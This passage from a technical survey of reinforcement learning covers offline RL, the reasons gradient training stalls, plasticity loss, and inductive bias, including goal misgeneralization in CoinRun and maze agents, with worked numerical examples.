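where π is the learner's policy and β is the policy that gathered the data. Suppose the recorded agent moved left 90% of the time, the targets are 10 for left and 11 for right, and the learner always moves right. With α = 0.5, the value of moving right falls by 0.5 × (1/0.1 − 1) = 4.5, to 6.5, while the value of moving left rises to 10.5. The learner goes back to moving left. If moving right really was worth 11, however, the penalty has made it miss the better action.

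Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the estimated value of the learner's policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. CQL helped most when data was scarce. With 1% of the Atari records, it scored 14,012 on Q*bert, while the best earlier method scored 384. With 10%, it did better than REM and another leading method on three of five games, but not on Seaquest or Asterix.

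### Turning values into a policy

Most of this work assumes that the value function is the weak point. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, using 15,488 training runs in eight environments. They trained a value function and then extracted a policy from it, varying the amount of data separately for each stage.

How the policy was extracted from the value function often mattered more than how the value function was trained. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) copies recorded actions, giving exponentially more weight to those with higher values. DDPG+BC instead adjusts the policy's action to increase Q, with a penalty for moving too far from the recorded action. It matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of environment and value-learning method. On a simulated walking robot with exploratory data, DDPG+BC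 scored 191 and AWR scored 99 with the same type of value function.

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) can only blend actions that the data contains, and a few examples can dominate its training. An example with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². But a better method of extracting the policy cannot make up for a value function that has learned too little. In a large maze with sparse rewards, the choice of value-learning method mattered more than the choice of extraction method.

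Park and colleagues then let offline agents continue learning from their own play in six tasks. They measured how far each policy's actions were from an expert's on the training states, on held-out states from the same dataset, and on the states the policy itself reached. In many tasks, only the error on the policy's own states fell. The agents had apparently learned about as much as they could on the dataset's states, and their remaining mistakes came from reaching unfamiliar states.

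More varied data can therefore be more useful than data from better play. When the researchers added noise to an expert's actions during data collection, the recorded play became worse but the policies trained on it generally improved. They also improved scores in many of the eight tasks they tested, without new data, by adjusting each action during play in the direction that increases the learned Q.

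### Long tasks

Standard methods can fail to learn a task even from data with good coverage. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) created datasets of up to a billion transitions for four difficult simulated robot tasks, including rearranging eight cubes and guiding a humanoid through a giant maze. They checked the coverage by showing that standard methods could solve versions of the tasks with fewer objects, using data from the same source. On the full tasks, the scores of four standard methods often levelled off far below the maximum, and all four methods failed completely on the eight cubes. Using networks with 591 million parameters, up to 35 times larger than the default, improved scores slightly on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

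The researchers traced part of the difficulty to bootstrapping. They tested agents on a combination lock in which a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. They compared ordinary DQN, which bootstraps from the value one step ahead, with a version that uses an n-step return, adding up 64 recorded rewards before bootstrapping. On a lock with 4,096 steps, this reduces the chain of estimates from 4,096 links to 64. If every link added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total error would fall from about 41 to 0.64. In the experiments, both versions fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true ones, and its performance dropped faster as the lock got longer.

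This is consistent with the tandem experiments, where bootstrapping played only a secondary role. The passive agents there had narrow data, so extrapolation was the main problem. The data for the lock covers every action, so accumulated bootstrapping error is the larger obstacle.

Long tasks can also make the policy itself hard to learn, because the right action may depend on a distant goal in a complicated way. A hierarchical policy splits the problem by choosing a nearby subgoal and then an action that leads towards it. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, combines a hierarchical policy with n-step returns. A version of SHARSA was the only method to make meaningful progress on all four tasks, though no method mastered them all.

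Shortening the horizon with n-step returns can make a good move look bad, because the return includes any mistakes the recorded agent made next. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three ways in which shortening the horizon can make it impossible to identify the optimal policy.

### How much of its own experience does an agent need?

Offline methods can now match or beat the agent that gathered the data when the dataset is large and varied. They are still less reliable on narrow data or long tasks, where letting the learner gather a little data itself often helps more than improving the algorithm, though the amount it needs depends on the setting.

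In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) repeated the tandem experiment on 55 Atari games with both agents sharing one replay memory. The passive agent controlled 10% of the episodes but scored well below the active one. The same problem affects Bootstrapped DQN, which explores with a group of agents that share their data. With ten agents, each produces only a tenth of its own training data, and in most games the individual agents did worse than a single Double-DQN. Letting them vote on each action made up for much of the loss. Lin and colleagues conclude that in most games where the group beat the single agent, the benefit came mainly from voting, not better exploration.

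Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on episodes simulated by that model. Across 31 tasks, passive agents commonly fell behind active ones, even though the rules of an environment are the same whoever is acting. The passive agents' policies learned to exploit errors in the model, which led the agents into unfamiliar states. Training only on the later, more skilful half of the active agent's data made the problem worse, while adding exploratory data helped.

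When the passive agents gathered an extra 10% of data themselves, they generally recovered the active agent's performance. Chen and colleagues achieved similar results with an average of 5.7% extra data by collecting it only when the model's predictions were much worse on the agent's own episodes than on the stored ones. That figure excludes the four test episodes that each agent played every 5,000 steps to check whether it needed more data.

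## Why does gradient training get stuck short of solutions the network could represent?

Training can stall even when data is plentiful. An agent that could play infinitely many episodes with its current policy would know the policy gradient exactly, but that gradient gives only the slope at the current weights. Following it may lead towards a mediocre policy. The slope may also be almost zero, or nearly the same whatever the right answer is. A network may also become harder to train the longer it has been learning.

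### Local optima and plateaus

The average return is like a landscape, with one horizontal direction for each weight and the return as the height. Gradient training moves uphill. It would always reach the top of a single smooth hill, but the landscape usually has a more complicated shape, even for very simple policies. Training can get stuck at a local optimum, a peak from which every small step leads down although a higher peak exists elsewhere, or on a plateau, a region so flat that the weights barely change.

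Suppose a robot passes two junctions and earns a reward of 1 for turning left at both, 0.5 for turning right at both, and nothing otherwise. Its policy has a single weight, which sets the probability p of turning left at either junction. The average return is p² + 0.5(1 − p)², which is 1 at p = 1, 0.5 at p = 0, and lowest at p = 1/3, where it is 1/3. If p starts below 1/3, following the gradient moves it toward 0, so the robot learns to always turn right and earns half of what it could with a different value of the same weight.

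A plateau can arise in an even simpler problem. Suppose there is one state with two actions, and the better action has an advantage of Δ in reward over the other. The policy takes it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is the only weight. This is the two-action case of the softmax, the function that usually turns a network's outputs into probabilities. The average return is a constant plus pΔ. Since p changes with θ at rate p(1 − p), the gradient is p(1 − p)Δ. If θ moves at that speed, p grows at

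dp/dt = p(1 − p) × p(1 − p)Δ = p²(1 − p)²Δ

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. When p is small, the growth rate is about p²Δ and the escape time is about 1/(pΔ). The exact time to reach p = 1/2 is

[1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p)] / Δ

With Δ = 1, this is about 108 units from p = 0.01 and 1,013 units from p = 0.001.

Two other kinds of training remove one factor of p from the growth rate. When the network learns from a teacher's labels of the better action, p grows at a rate of p(1 − p)². With the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how strongly the weights affect the policy, the rate is p(1 − p)Δ. In both cases, the escape time grows only with the logarithm of 1/p.

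| Starting probability of the better action | Policy gradient | Natural policy gradient | Supervised labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,027 | 13.8 | 14.8 |

The times are in units of t, with Δ = 1. The two policy gradient columns assume exact gradients, so they leave out the time an agent would wait to sample the better action.

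### How long exact gradients can take

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that training a softmax policy with exact gradients eventually leads to the best policy if each state-action pair has its own weight and training episodes have some chance of starting in every state. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) strengthened the result by showing that, after t updates, the policy's expected return falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times 1/t. That constant can be enormous because it grows as the smallest probability the policy gives a best action during training approaches zero.

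A variant of the junction example shows why the starting states matter. The robot has separate weights for the first junction, the one it reaches by turning left, and the one it reaches by turning right. Every probability starts at 50%, except that the robot turns left at the left-hand junction only 1% of the time. Turning left first is initially worth 0.01 and turning right first is worth 0.25, so training makes left turns at the first junction rarer. The robot then reaches the left-hand junction less often, which slows its improvement there. Turning left first eventually becomes the better choice, but with exact gradients this takes more than 10¹⁹ units of t. If half the training episodes start at the left-hand junction, it takes a few hundred.

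*Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar problem in a 5 × 5 gridworld with a fixed starting position, a good reward in one corner and a worse one in another. Even with exact gradients, about a quarter of random initial policies ended up at the worse reward. The area around that solution was almost flat, and a valley of poor policies separated it from the better one. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices random, and phasing it out during training eliminated these failures. Exact gradients have no sampling noise for the bonus to reduce, so it must have helped by changing the optimization landscape.

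Starting episodes everywhere does not guarantee reasonable speed. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built a chain-like environment with at most three actions per state, where training starts from a random policy and episodes start in all states equally often. Just to reduce the average shortfall to 0.07, exact gradients need at least

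(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps, where |S| is the number of states, η is the step size, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The exponent itself grows exponentially with the horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The delay builds up along the chain, because each main state takes at least the 1.5th power of the time needed by the main state two places before it. Ignoring constants, ten such links turn a million steps into about 10³⁴⁶.

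This environment was built to be a worst case, and the natural policy gradient avoids the problem. Agarwal and colleagues proved that this method comes within ε of the best return in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, however many states there are. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum return of 100, it needs at most 20,000 steps to come within 1 point. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why PPO and TRPO, which both build on natural gradients, work well in practice. Another remedy is to penalise the policy as any action's probability approaches zero. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) gives a polynomial bound for that method.

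None of these guarantees covers a network that shares weights between states, as the robot with one weight did. Practical agents also have to estimate their gradients. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) examined PPO and TRPO on simulated robots, where standard implementations use about 2,000 state–action pairs per estimate. On a humanoid robot, these estimates correlated poorly with a reference gradient computed from ten million pairs, and the correlation was sometimes zero or negative. The estimates also became less accurate as training went on. The reward landscape looked jagged when measured with 2,000 pairs but fairly smooth with many more, so some of the apparent roughness was sampling error. The agents kept improving despite the poor estimates, and the researchers could not explain how gradient quality affects the final result.

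### Learning one thing at a time

When a network shares weights between situations, progress in one can undo progress in another. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) showed that this can create long plateaus when the agent also learns from its own behaviour. The paper's smallest example has two situations and two actions, with a different action correct in each. The policy has one weight for each situation and a shared weight that favours the same action in both.

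Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations. With exact policy gradients, J₂ changes at rate

2[J₂(1 − J₂)]² − J₁(1 − J₁) × J₂(1 − J₂)

and swapping J₁ and J₂ gives the rate for J₁. The subtracted term is the interference. If J₁ = 0.3 and J₂ = 0.05, J₁ rises at a rate of 0.078 while J₂ falls at a rate of 0.005. J₂ keeps falling until the agent has nearly mastered the first situation. By then the agent may almost never act correctly in the second, so it faces the same kind of plateau as in the two-action problem.

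Among runs that started with low performance, 20% crossed a plateau where progress slowed to a rate of 0.00001 or less. With eight situations, agents typically passed through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the last. The problem disappeared when the team gave each situation its own weights, labelled the correct actions, or gathered data with a policy that chose uniformly at random. Random choice works here because each reward depends on a single action, but it is useless in a long combination lock.

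Schaul and colleagues expect the same effect in deep networks that learn from their own behaviour, because interference between tasks is common in such networks. However, their exact analysis covers only small problems without sequences of decisions.

### When the gradient contains almost no information

The gradient on a plateau is weak but still points in a useful direction, whereas in the parity problem it contains almost no information about the right answer. The parity problem is to find a secret subset of bit positions from odd-or-even labels. Golowich and colleagues' exploration result is based on the same task, but here the labels contain no errors.

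In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network to compute parities of bit strings. Its single hidden layer had ten ReLU units per input bit, which is enough to represent every parity. Training became harder as the strings got longer, and at about 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

The gradient contains so little information because the possible answers are unrelated to one another. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and the network trains on squared error. For each weight, the only part of the gradient that depends on the secret subset is the average, over all inputs, of

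label × (change in the network's output per unit change in the weight)

This average measures the correlation between the correct parity and the network's sensitivity to that weight. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so their correlation is zero. With d bits, there are 2ᵈ such parities, and no function can correlate strongly with many of them. The squares of its correlations with all 2ᵈ parities add up to at most its own average square. If G² is the average squared size of the network's sensitivity to its weights, the variance of the gradient across possible targets is therefore at most

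G²/2ᵈ

At 30 bits, the typical difference that the secret subset makes to the gradient is at most about G/33,000. A batch of 256 examples has sampling noise of up to about G/16, which hides that difference. Averaging the noise down to the size of the signal could take about a billion examples per step. The bound applies to every architecture, so a deeper or wider network would have the same problem.

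Kim and Suzuki note in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) that the same data would be enough for a learner that solved linear equations. The network's shortfall is therefore a training gap. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) adds that the 2017 analysis does not prove that stochastic gradient descent, which uses small batches, must fail. With the right algorithm, a learner can reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual random inputs. The 2017 result also depends on the subset being unknown, since a suitable network can learn, for example, the parity of all the bits.

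### How intermediate steps help

Breaking the problem into smaller steps can make it learnable. Kim and Suzuki represent the parity of eight secret bits as a tree of seven two-bit parities: four for pairs of input bits, two for pairs of those results, and one for the final answer. They prove that a simple one-layer transformer can learn the whole tree in a single gradient update if the training data includes the correct result of every step. Thirty bits have only 435 pairs, compared with about a billion subsets, so the gradient for a two-bit step contains far more information.

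The proof relies heavily on correct, supplied intermediate results and on a fixed function in the transformer that suits two-bit parities. If the model must build each step on its own earlier results instead, it can still learn efficiently, but it needs extra data to check whether those steps make sense.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found a similar benefit with images. Each example contained several pictures of a line sloping up or down, and the label was the parity of the slopes. A network trained only on this final label learned slowly, and with enough pictures per example it made no progress even after 20,000 training steps. Networks that also learned from the individual slopes improved much faster, though they were trained for only 2,500 steps.

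Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied training when worked examples are rare. They trained transformers from scratch to read a string of 50 bits and output its parity. In 25% of the examples, the answer gave the running parity after each bit, while the rest gave only the final parity. After next-token training on about 10 million examples, the models still did no better than chance when they always chose the most likely next token.

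The models had learned the worked method but rarely used it. They could not compute the parity in one step, so their short answers were guesses. The first token of a worked answer copies the first bit, and a short answer matches that token half the time. When a quarter of the examples are worked, a model that has produced this token gives a relative weight of 0.75/2 = 0.375 to stopping and 0.25 to continuing, so it stops. Continuing becomes more likely than stopping only if more than a third of the examples are worked, which is the threshold the team observed.

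Reinforcement learning shifts the balance between worked and short answers by rewarding correct ones. Worked answers are always correct and short ones are correct half the time, so training only on correct answers doubles the odds of a worked answer in each round. One round takes the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, raising the share of worked answers from 25% to 40%, which is above the threshold. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100% after very few additional examples. Reinforcement learning sometimes failed when it started before the models had learned the worked method.

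Tsilivis and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified linear model, as long as the share of worked examples is not exponentially small. They attribute the failure of next-token prediction to a lack of examples and rule out network size and depth as the cause. But solving linear equations would give the answer from about 50 examples, so the shortage comes from how the network learns.

### Plasticity loss

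Training can get stuck even from fresh weights because of local optima, plateaus or parity. Plasticity loss, by contrast, develops during training and makes a network less able to fit new targets than a freshly initialised one. Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026) explain in *AltNet* that reinforcement learning is especially prone to plasticity loss because the agent's data and bootstrapped targets keep changing, even when the task stays the same.

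In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin and colleagues described agents that overfit to their early experience and then learned poorly from later data. They periodically reset the agents' network weights but kept the replay memory, which often improved performance substantially. The reset network had the same architecture and the same recorded experience as the old one, so the old network's shortfall came largely from its training rather than from a limit on what it could represent.

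Lyle and colleagues found that networks could gradually lose the ability to fit changing targets within a single task. Dohare and colleagues found that networks trained on one task after another became less able to learn with each new task. In 2023, Sokar and colleagues found that more and more units in reinforcement learning networks became inactive during training. Their method, ReDo, detects these dormant units and gives them new weights.

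A ReLU unit whose input is negative for every example outputs zero and receives no gradient, so its own weights stop changing and it can stay inactive permanently. Networks may also lose feature rank, meaning the final hidden layer produces fewer independent features for the output layer to combine. Weights often grow as well, so a step of the same size changes them proportionally less.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, add an explanation based on replay memory. If the memory keeps everything, the newest episode makes up only 1/k of the data after k episodes, so after 1,000 episodes a surprising new result has a thousandth of the total weight in the gradient. They propose sampling recent experience more often, which improved several algorithms on Atari games and simulated robots. The 1/k rule is an idealisation, because practical memories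 discard old data and changing targets also contribute to the gradient.

No single measurement reliably detects plasticity loss. Feature rank, for example, can be high in a network that cannot learn its next task at all. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a network. With 100 inputs, its features have a rank of 98, but the new task changes the required outputs only for the other two inputs. Those two activate none of the hidden units, so the gradient is exactly zero. The paper instead proposes measuring the strength and consistency of the gradient on the new task, which predicted learning better in its experiments on supervised tasks.

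### Resets and other remedies

Resetting the whole network restores its ability to learn but erases what it has learned, so performance drops sharply until it relearns the task from the replay memory. This drop could be dangerous for a physical robot. To avoid this, AltNet uses two networks that take turns controlling the agent. When the active network's turn ends, AltNet resets its weights and trains it on the shared replay memory while the other network acts.

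Maheshwari and colleagues tested AltNet on four simulated robot tasks with SAC. They measured the area under the learning curve, which increases with both learning speed and final performance. AltNet's average area was about 38% larger than SAC's and 12% larger than that of ordinary resets. AltNet performed almost as well when its two networks together had no more weights than a single SAC network, so the extra weights did not explain its advantage.

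The same experiments show that more training on the same amount of experience can make an agent worse. Increasing the gradient steps per environment step from one to four lowered SAC's average from 430 to 409. With ordinary resets, which help the network keep learning, the same increase raised the average from 467 to 565.

Gentler remedies reset only inactive units, add noise to the weights, or pull the weights back towards their initial values. Layer normalisation rescales the activity in each layer, which helps keep units from getting stuck and makes larger networks easier to train. How well each remedy works depends on the architecture and the task.

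### How noise and gradual change affect plasticity

Much of the evidence for plasticity loss comes from tests in which the task changes suddenly. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) compared sudden and gradual changes. In one test, they trained a network to match images of handwritten digits to arbitrary labels, which changed with each new task. With sudden changes, training accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. When they blended each set of labels into the next in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed near 100% for most of the experiment.

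The proposed explanation is that a small change in the data or targets moves the current solution only slightly, so gradient steps can follow it, while a sudden change may leave the network in a poor part of the new loss landscape. The experiments used supervised image and text tasks, so they do not show how severe the problem is in reinforcement learning. An agent's data often changes gradually as its policy improves, but finding a new room or reward can change its targets abruptly.

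Noise can worsen or relieve plasticity loss. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC on three simulated robot tasks while adding random noise to its observations or actions. To measure plasticity, they periodically trained a copy of the value network to fit its own outputs plus random offsets, and recorded how much of the error this removed in a fixed number of steps.

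On the two harder tasks, making a four-legged robot run and a humanoid walk, observation noise tended to reduce plasticity. On the easiest task, making a two-legged robot run, it increased plasticity on average. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that the noise stopped the agent from settling too early on a simple behaviour. Across all three tasks, periodic resets helped more as observation noise increased, while under action noise their benefit remained but did not grow. Resets alone did better than resets combined with layer normalisation at every level of observation noise.

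In the hardest noisy setting for the four-legged robot, the main problem was that SAC's value estimates grew out of control, rather than that the network gradually lost plasticity. Training never recovered. Layer normalisation helped mainly by preventing this divergence, while resets both stabilised the values and restored plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that keeping value learning stable matters more in noisy environments than preventing overfitting to early data. But the values diverged on only one of the two hard tasks. On the other, the humanoid also learned poorly under heavy noise, but its value estimates did not grow in the same way, and neither resets nor normalisation helped much.

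## Which behaviour does training pick when several fit the experience?

An agent can do well in training and still fail in new situations. A rich function class usually contains many policies that earn full reward on the training data but may behave very differently elsewhere. Because these policies earn the same reward in training, which one the agent learns depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to learn one function rather than another when both fit the data.

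No learner can generalise without a bias towards some of the behaviours that fit its experience. There are 128 strings of 7 bits, and so 2¹²⁸ ways to label every string with 0 or 1. If a learner has seen the correct labels of 64 strings, about 18 quintillion labellings (2⁶⁴) still fit. For each unseen string, half of these labellings give 0 and half give 1, so a learner that treated them all alike could only guess.

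### Where the preference comes from

Suppose a network has to output +1 for yellow lines and −1 for red gems. Its inputs are colour (3 for yellow, −3 for red) and shape (1 for a line, −1 for a gem). Its output is w₁ × colour + w₂ × shape. Any weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the examples perfectly, including weights that use only colour or only shape.

If both weights start at zero, gradient steps change w₁ three times as fast as w₂, because the colour number is three times as large. Training ends at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. The output for a yellow gem is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the network treats it as a yellow line.

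Other choices lead to other solutions:

- An optimiser that moves every weight by the same amount ends at 0.25 for both, which gives shape more influence.
- A network that starts at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 already fits the data, so it never changes and goes by shape alone.
- Training on black-and-white pictures first, with the colour number at 0, leads to those same weights, and colour pictures shown later do not alter them.
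- An architecture that converts its input to greyscale can only learn shape.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran a similar test on an agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where the route to the gem crossed the red line. The result shows a preference for colour, but not whether the architecture, the optimiser or something else produced it.

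### Two accounts of simplicity

Large networks often generalise well even though they have enough weights to memorise their data. A common explanation is that they favour simple functions, but researchers disagree about why they do.

According to one account, simple functions take up most of the space of possible weights. In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) study the map from a network's weights to the function it computes. Many settings of the weights give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others.

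Random weights produce some functions more often than others, even in a single unit. A unit with two inputs, each +1 or −1, that outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions. If we draw w₁, w₂ and b independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the six functions that ignore at least one input each come up 10.8% of the time, while the eight that depend on both each come up 4.4% of the time.

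Suppose the unit must output 1 for (+1, +1) and (+1, −1), and 0 for (−1, −1). It can use the first input alone, or it can compute OR, which gives 1 if either input is +1. If we keep drawing weights until they fit the three examples, we get the simpler function, which uses only the first input, 71% of the time.

For larger networks, Valle-Pérez and colleagues use a bound from algorithmic information theory:

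P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights give the function f, K(f) is roughly the length of its shortest description in bits, and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. If a = 1, a description 20 bits longer lowers the bound by a factor of about a million. The theory proves only that any strong bias must stay within this limit, not that a given network favours simple functions. The bound also allows some simple functions to be rare.

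The other account is that gradient training learns some features before others, as it did with colour. One example is spectral bias, the tendency to fit the slowly varying parts of a function first. In a common linear approximation of training, the error in each part shrinks exponentially at its own rate. If the rates are 1 for a slow wave and 0.01 for a fast one, after 5 units of time 0.7% of the slow wave's error remains, compared with 95% of the fast wave's. When the slow wave alone fits the training examples, there is no error left to make the network learn a fast one.

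The two accounts lead to different predictions about changing the training method. If the result depends on how much of weight space each function occupies, any method that finds weights fitting the data should usually produce similar functions. Chiang and colleagues tested this in 2022 by drawing weights at random until a network fitted a small training set. The resulting networks generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. In 2020, Mingard and colleagues had found that the functions gradient training reaches most often are largely those that random sampling would favour.

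However, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas showed in 2019 that a bad starting point can undo the preference. Networks trained first on random labels and then on the correct ones fitted the correct labels perfectly, but generalised much worse than networks trained from fresh weights. Both sets of networks had the same architecture, so the volume of each function was also the same.

Volume may therefore explain much of what happens when training starts from random weights, while the path of training matters more when the starting weights are unusual. All of this evidence comes from supervised learning. Reinforcement learning on a pretrained language model does not start from random weights, so volume may be a poor guide to its effects.

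### The coin at the end of the level

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. In the test levels, the researchers put it in random places that the agent could reach. The agents still dodged and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

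Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a goal other than the rewarded one. The reward was correctly specified, but running right and reaching the coin were equally successful in every training level.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with the same amount of training. The agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that runs right will often touch the coin by accident, and the paper suggests that the trained agent may owe its advantage entirely to being better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

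When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably, and increasing that share helped further. The network, reward and algorithm were the same, so the original network could already represent a policy that seeks the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a replication in which placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to find it anywhere in a level.

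Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was moved elsewhere, the agents still went to that corner. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training. The agents did better as this region grew, but they continued to rely on location until it was quite large.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the real one or gives more frequent feedback. In another of their games, the agent needs keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the ratio was reversed, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless.

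The CoinRun agents also show that one network can learn two different substitutes from the same experience. Their policy and value estimate shared most of their layers. The value estimate was highest next to the end wall, and a coin had no discernible effect on it. Yet when the researchers let agents pass through the wall, the agents kept running right in all 114 cases, away from the position with the highest estimated value. This may be because moving right is usually the correct action, while the wall is a better sign that a reward is close. If so, the function that training picks depends partly on what each output has to predict.

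Whether such an agent has a goal depends partly on how we define a goal. Langosco and colleagues compare how well two kinds of model explain an agent's movements. One treats the agent as heading for some goal, and the other treats it as a device that follows fixed rules for what to do beside each type of square. In a simple gridworld, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy moving towards the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a policy that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. Both policies were scripted, and the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

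### Acting well without knowing the task

No learner could determine from the fixed-coin levels whether the coin or the end of the level mattered. But a learner that recognised this uncertainty could cover both possibilities by taking a few extra steps to touch the coin on its way to the end. Standard training does not encourage this caution, because the detour never earns extra reward in the training levels.

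*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) shows that the same problem arises even when the new levels come from the same distribution as the training levels. Its example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. The robot can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map of the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would have done better to look through the windows.

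In one experiment, an agent guesses what a picture of clothing shows, loses a point for each wrong answer, and keeps guessing until it is right. A DQN agent learned to give the same answer every time it saw the same picture. This is optimal on the training pictures, which it always gets right, but on a new picture the agent may repeat a wrong answer indefinitely. Agents that switched to random guesses after a mistake, or worked through the labels by elimination, did just as well in training and better on new pictures.

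Suppose there are 10 labels, the first guess is right 90% of the time, and an episode ends after 20 guesses. An agent that repeats its first guess loses 0.1 × 20 = 2 points on average. If an agent instead tries the remaining labels in random order when its first guess fails, it makes 5 wrong guesses on average, including the first, so it loses 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points.

Ghosh and colleagues describe the situation as an epistemic POMDP, a decision problem in which the agent cannot see everything that matters. At the start of each episode, chance picks one of the environments that are consistent with the training data. The agent sees the state as usual but not which environment it is in. If D is the training data and J(π) is the return of policy π in the true environment, then

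return of π in the epistemic POMDP = average of J(π), given D

The policy with the highest return in this problem therefore also has the highest expected return in new situations. It may have to remember earlier observations or act randomly, even though the best policy in each environment does neither. A better image classifier would reduce the losses, but the agent would still need a way to recover from any mistakes the classifier still made.

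The average also depends on the probability assigned to each environment before training, and the result holds only if those probabilities are right, so inductive bias is still necessary. Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, approximates the problem with a group of policies. It generalised significantly better than standard methods on several games in Procgen, the collection that includes CoinRun.

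### Staying close to the starting model

For a language model, the starting weights are already the result of extensive training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning tends to pick the solution closest to this starting model. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the models' output probabilities:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

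where π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained one, and the sum runs over all outputs y.

Suppose the starting model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, the correct answer B 30% of the time, and an equally correct answer C 10% of the time. Discarding the wrong answers leaves B at 75% and C at 25%, a divergence of 0.92 from the starting model. Training on labels from a teacher who always chooses C would move the model to 100% C, a divergence of 2.30. Both trained models are always right, but the one that still gives both answers has changed less.

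Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among all policies that always succeed, policy gradient training converges to the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀), where π₀ is the starting policy. The proof assumes a finite set of outputs, a reward of 0 or 1, a convex set of representable policies and some regularity conditions. It also treats training as a series of idealised steps, and ordinary gradients can behave differently. For example, if each answer has its own softmax weight, and correct answer B starts out three times as likely as correct answer C, the exact policy gradient raises B's probability faster than C's, so B's share of the two rises above 75%. The natural policy gradient keeps the ratio at 3:1.

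One set of experiments compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce supplied answers. A 3-billion-parameter language model was trained on maths, science questions or tool use, and a robot model was trained to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while leaving performance on unrelated tests almost unchanged. When supervised fine-tuning achieved similar gains, the models lost much more of their earlier ability.

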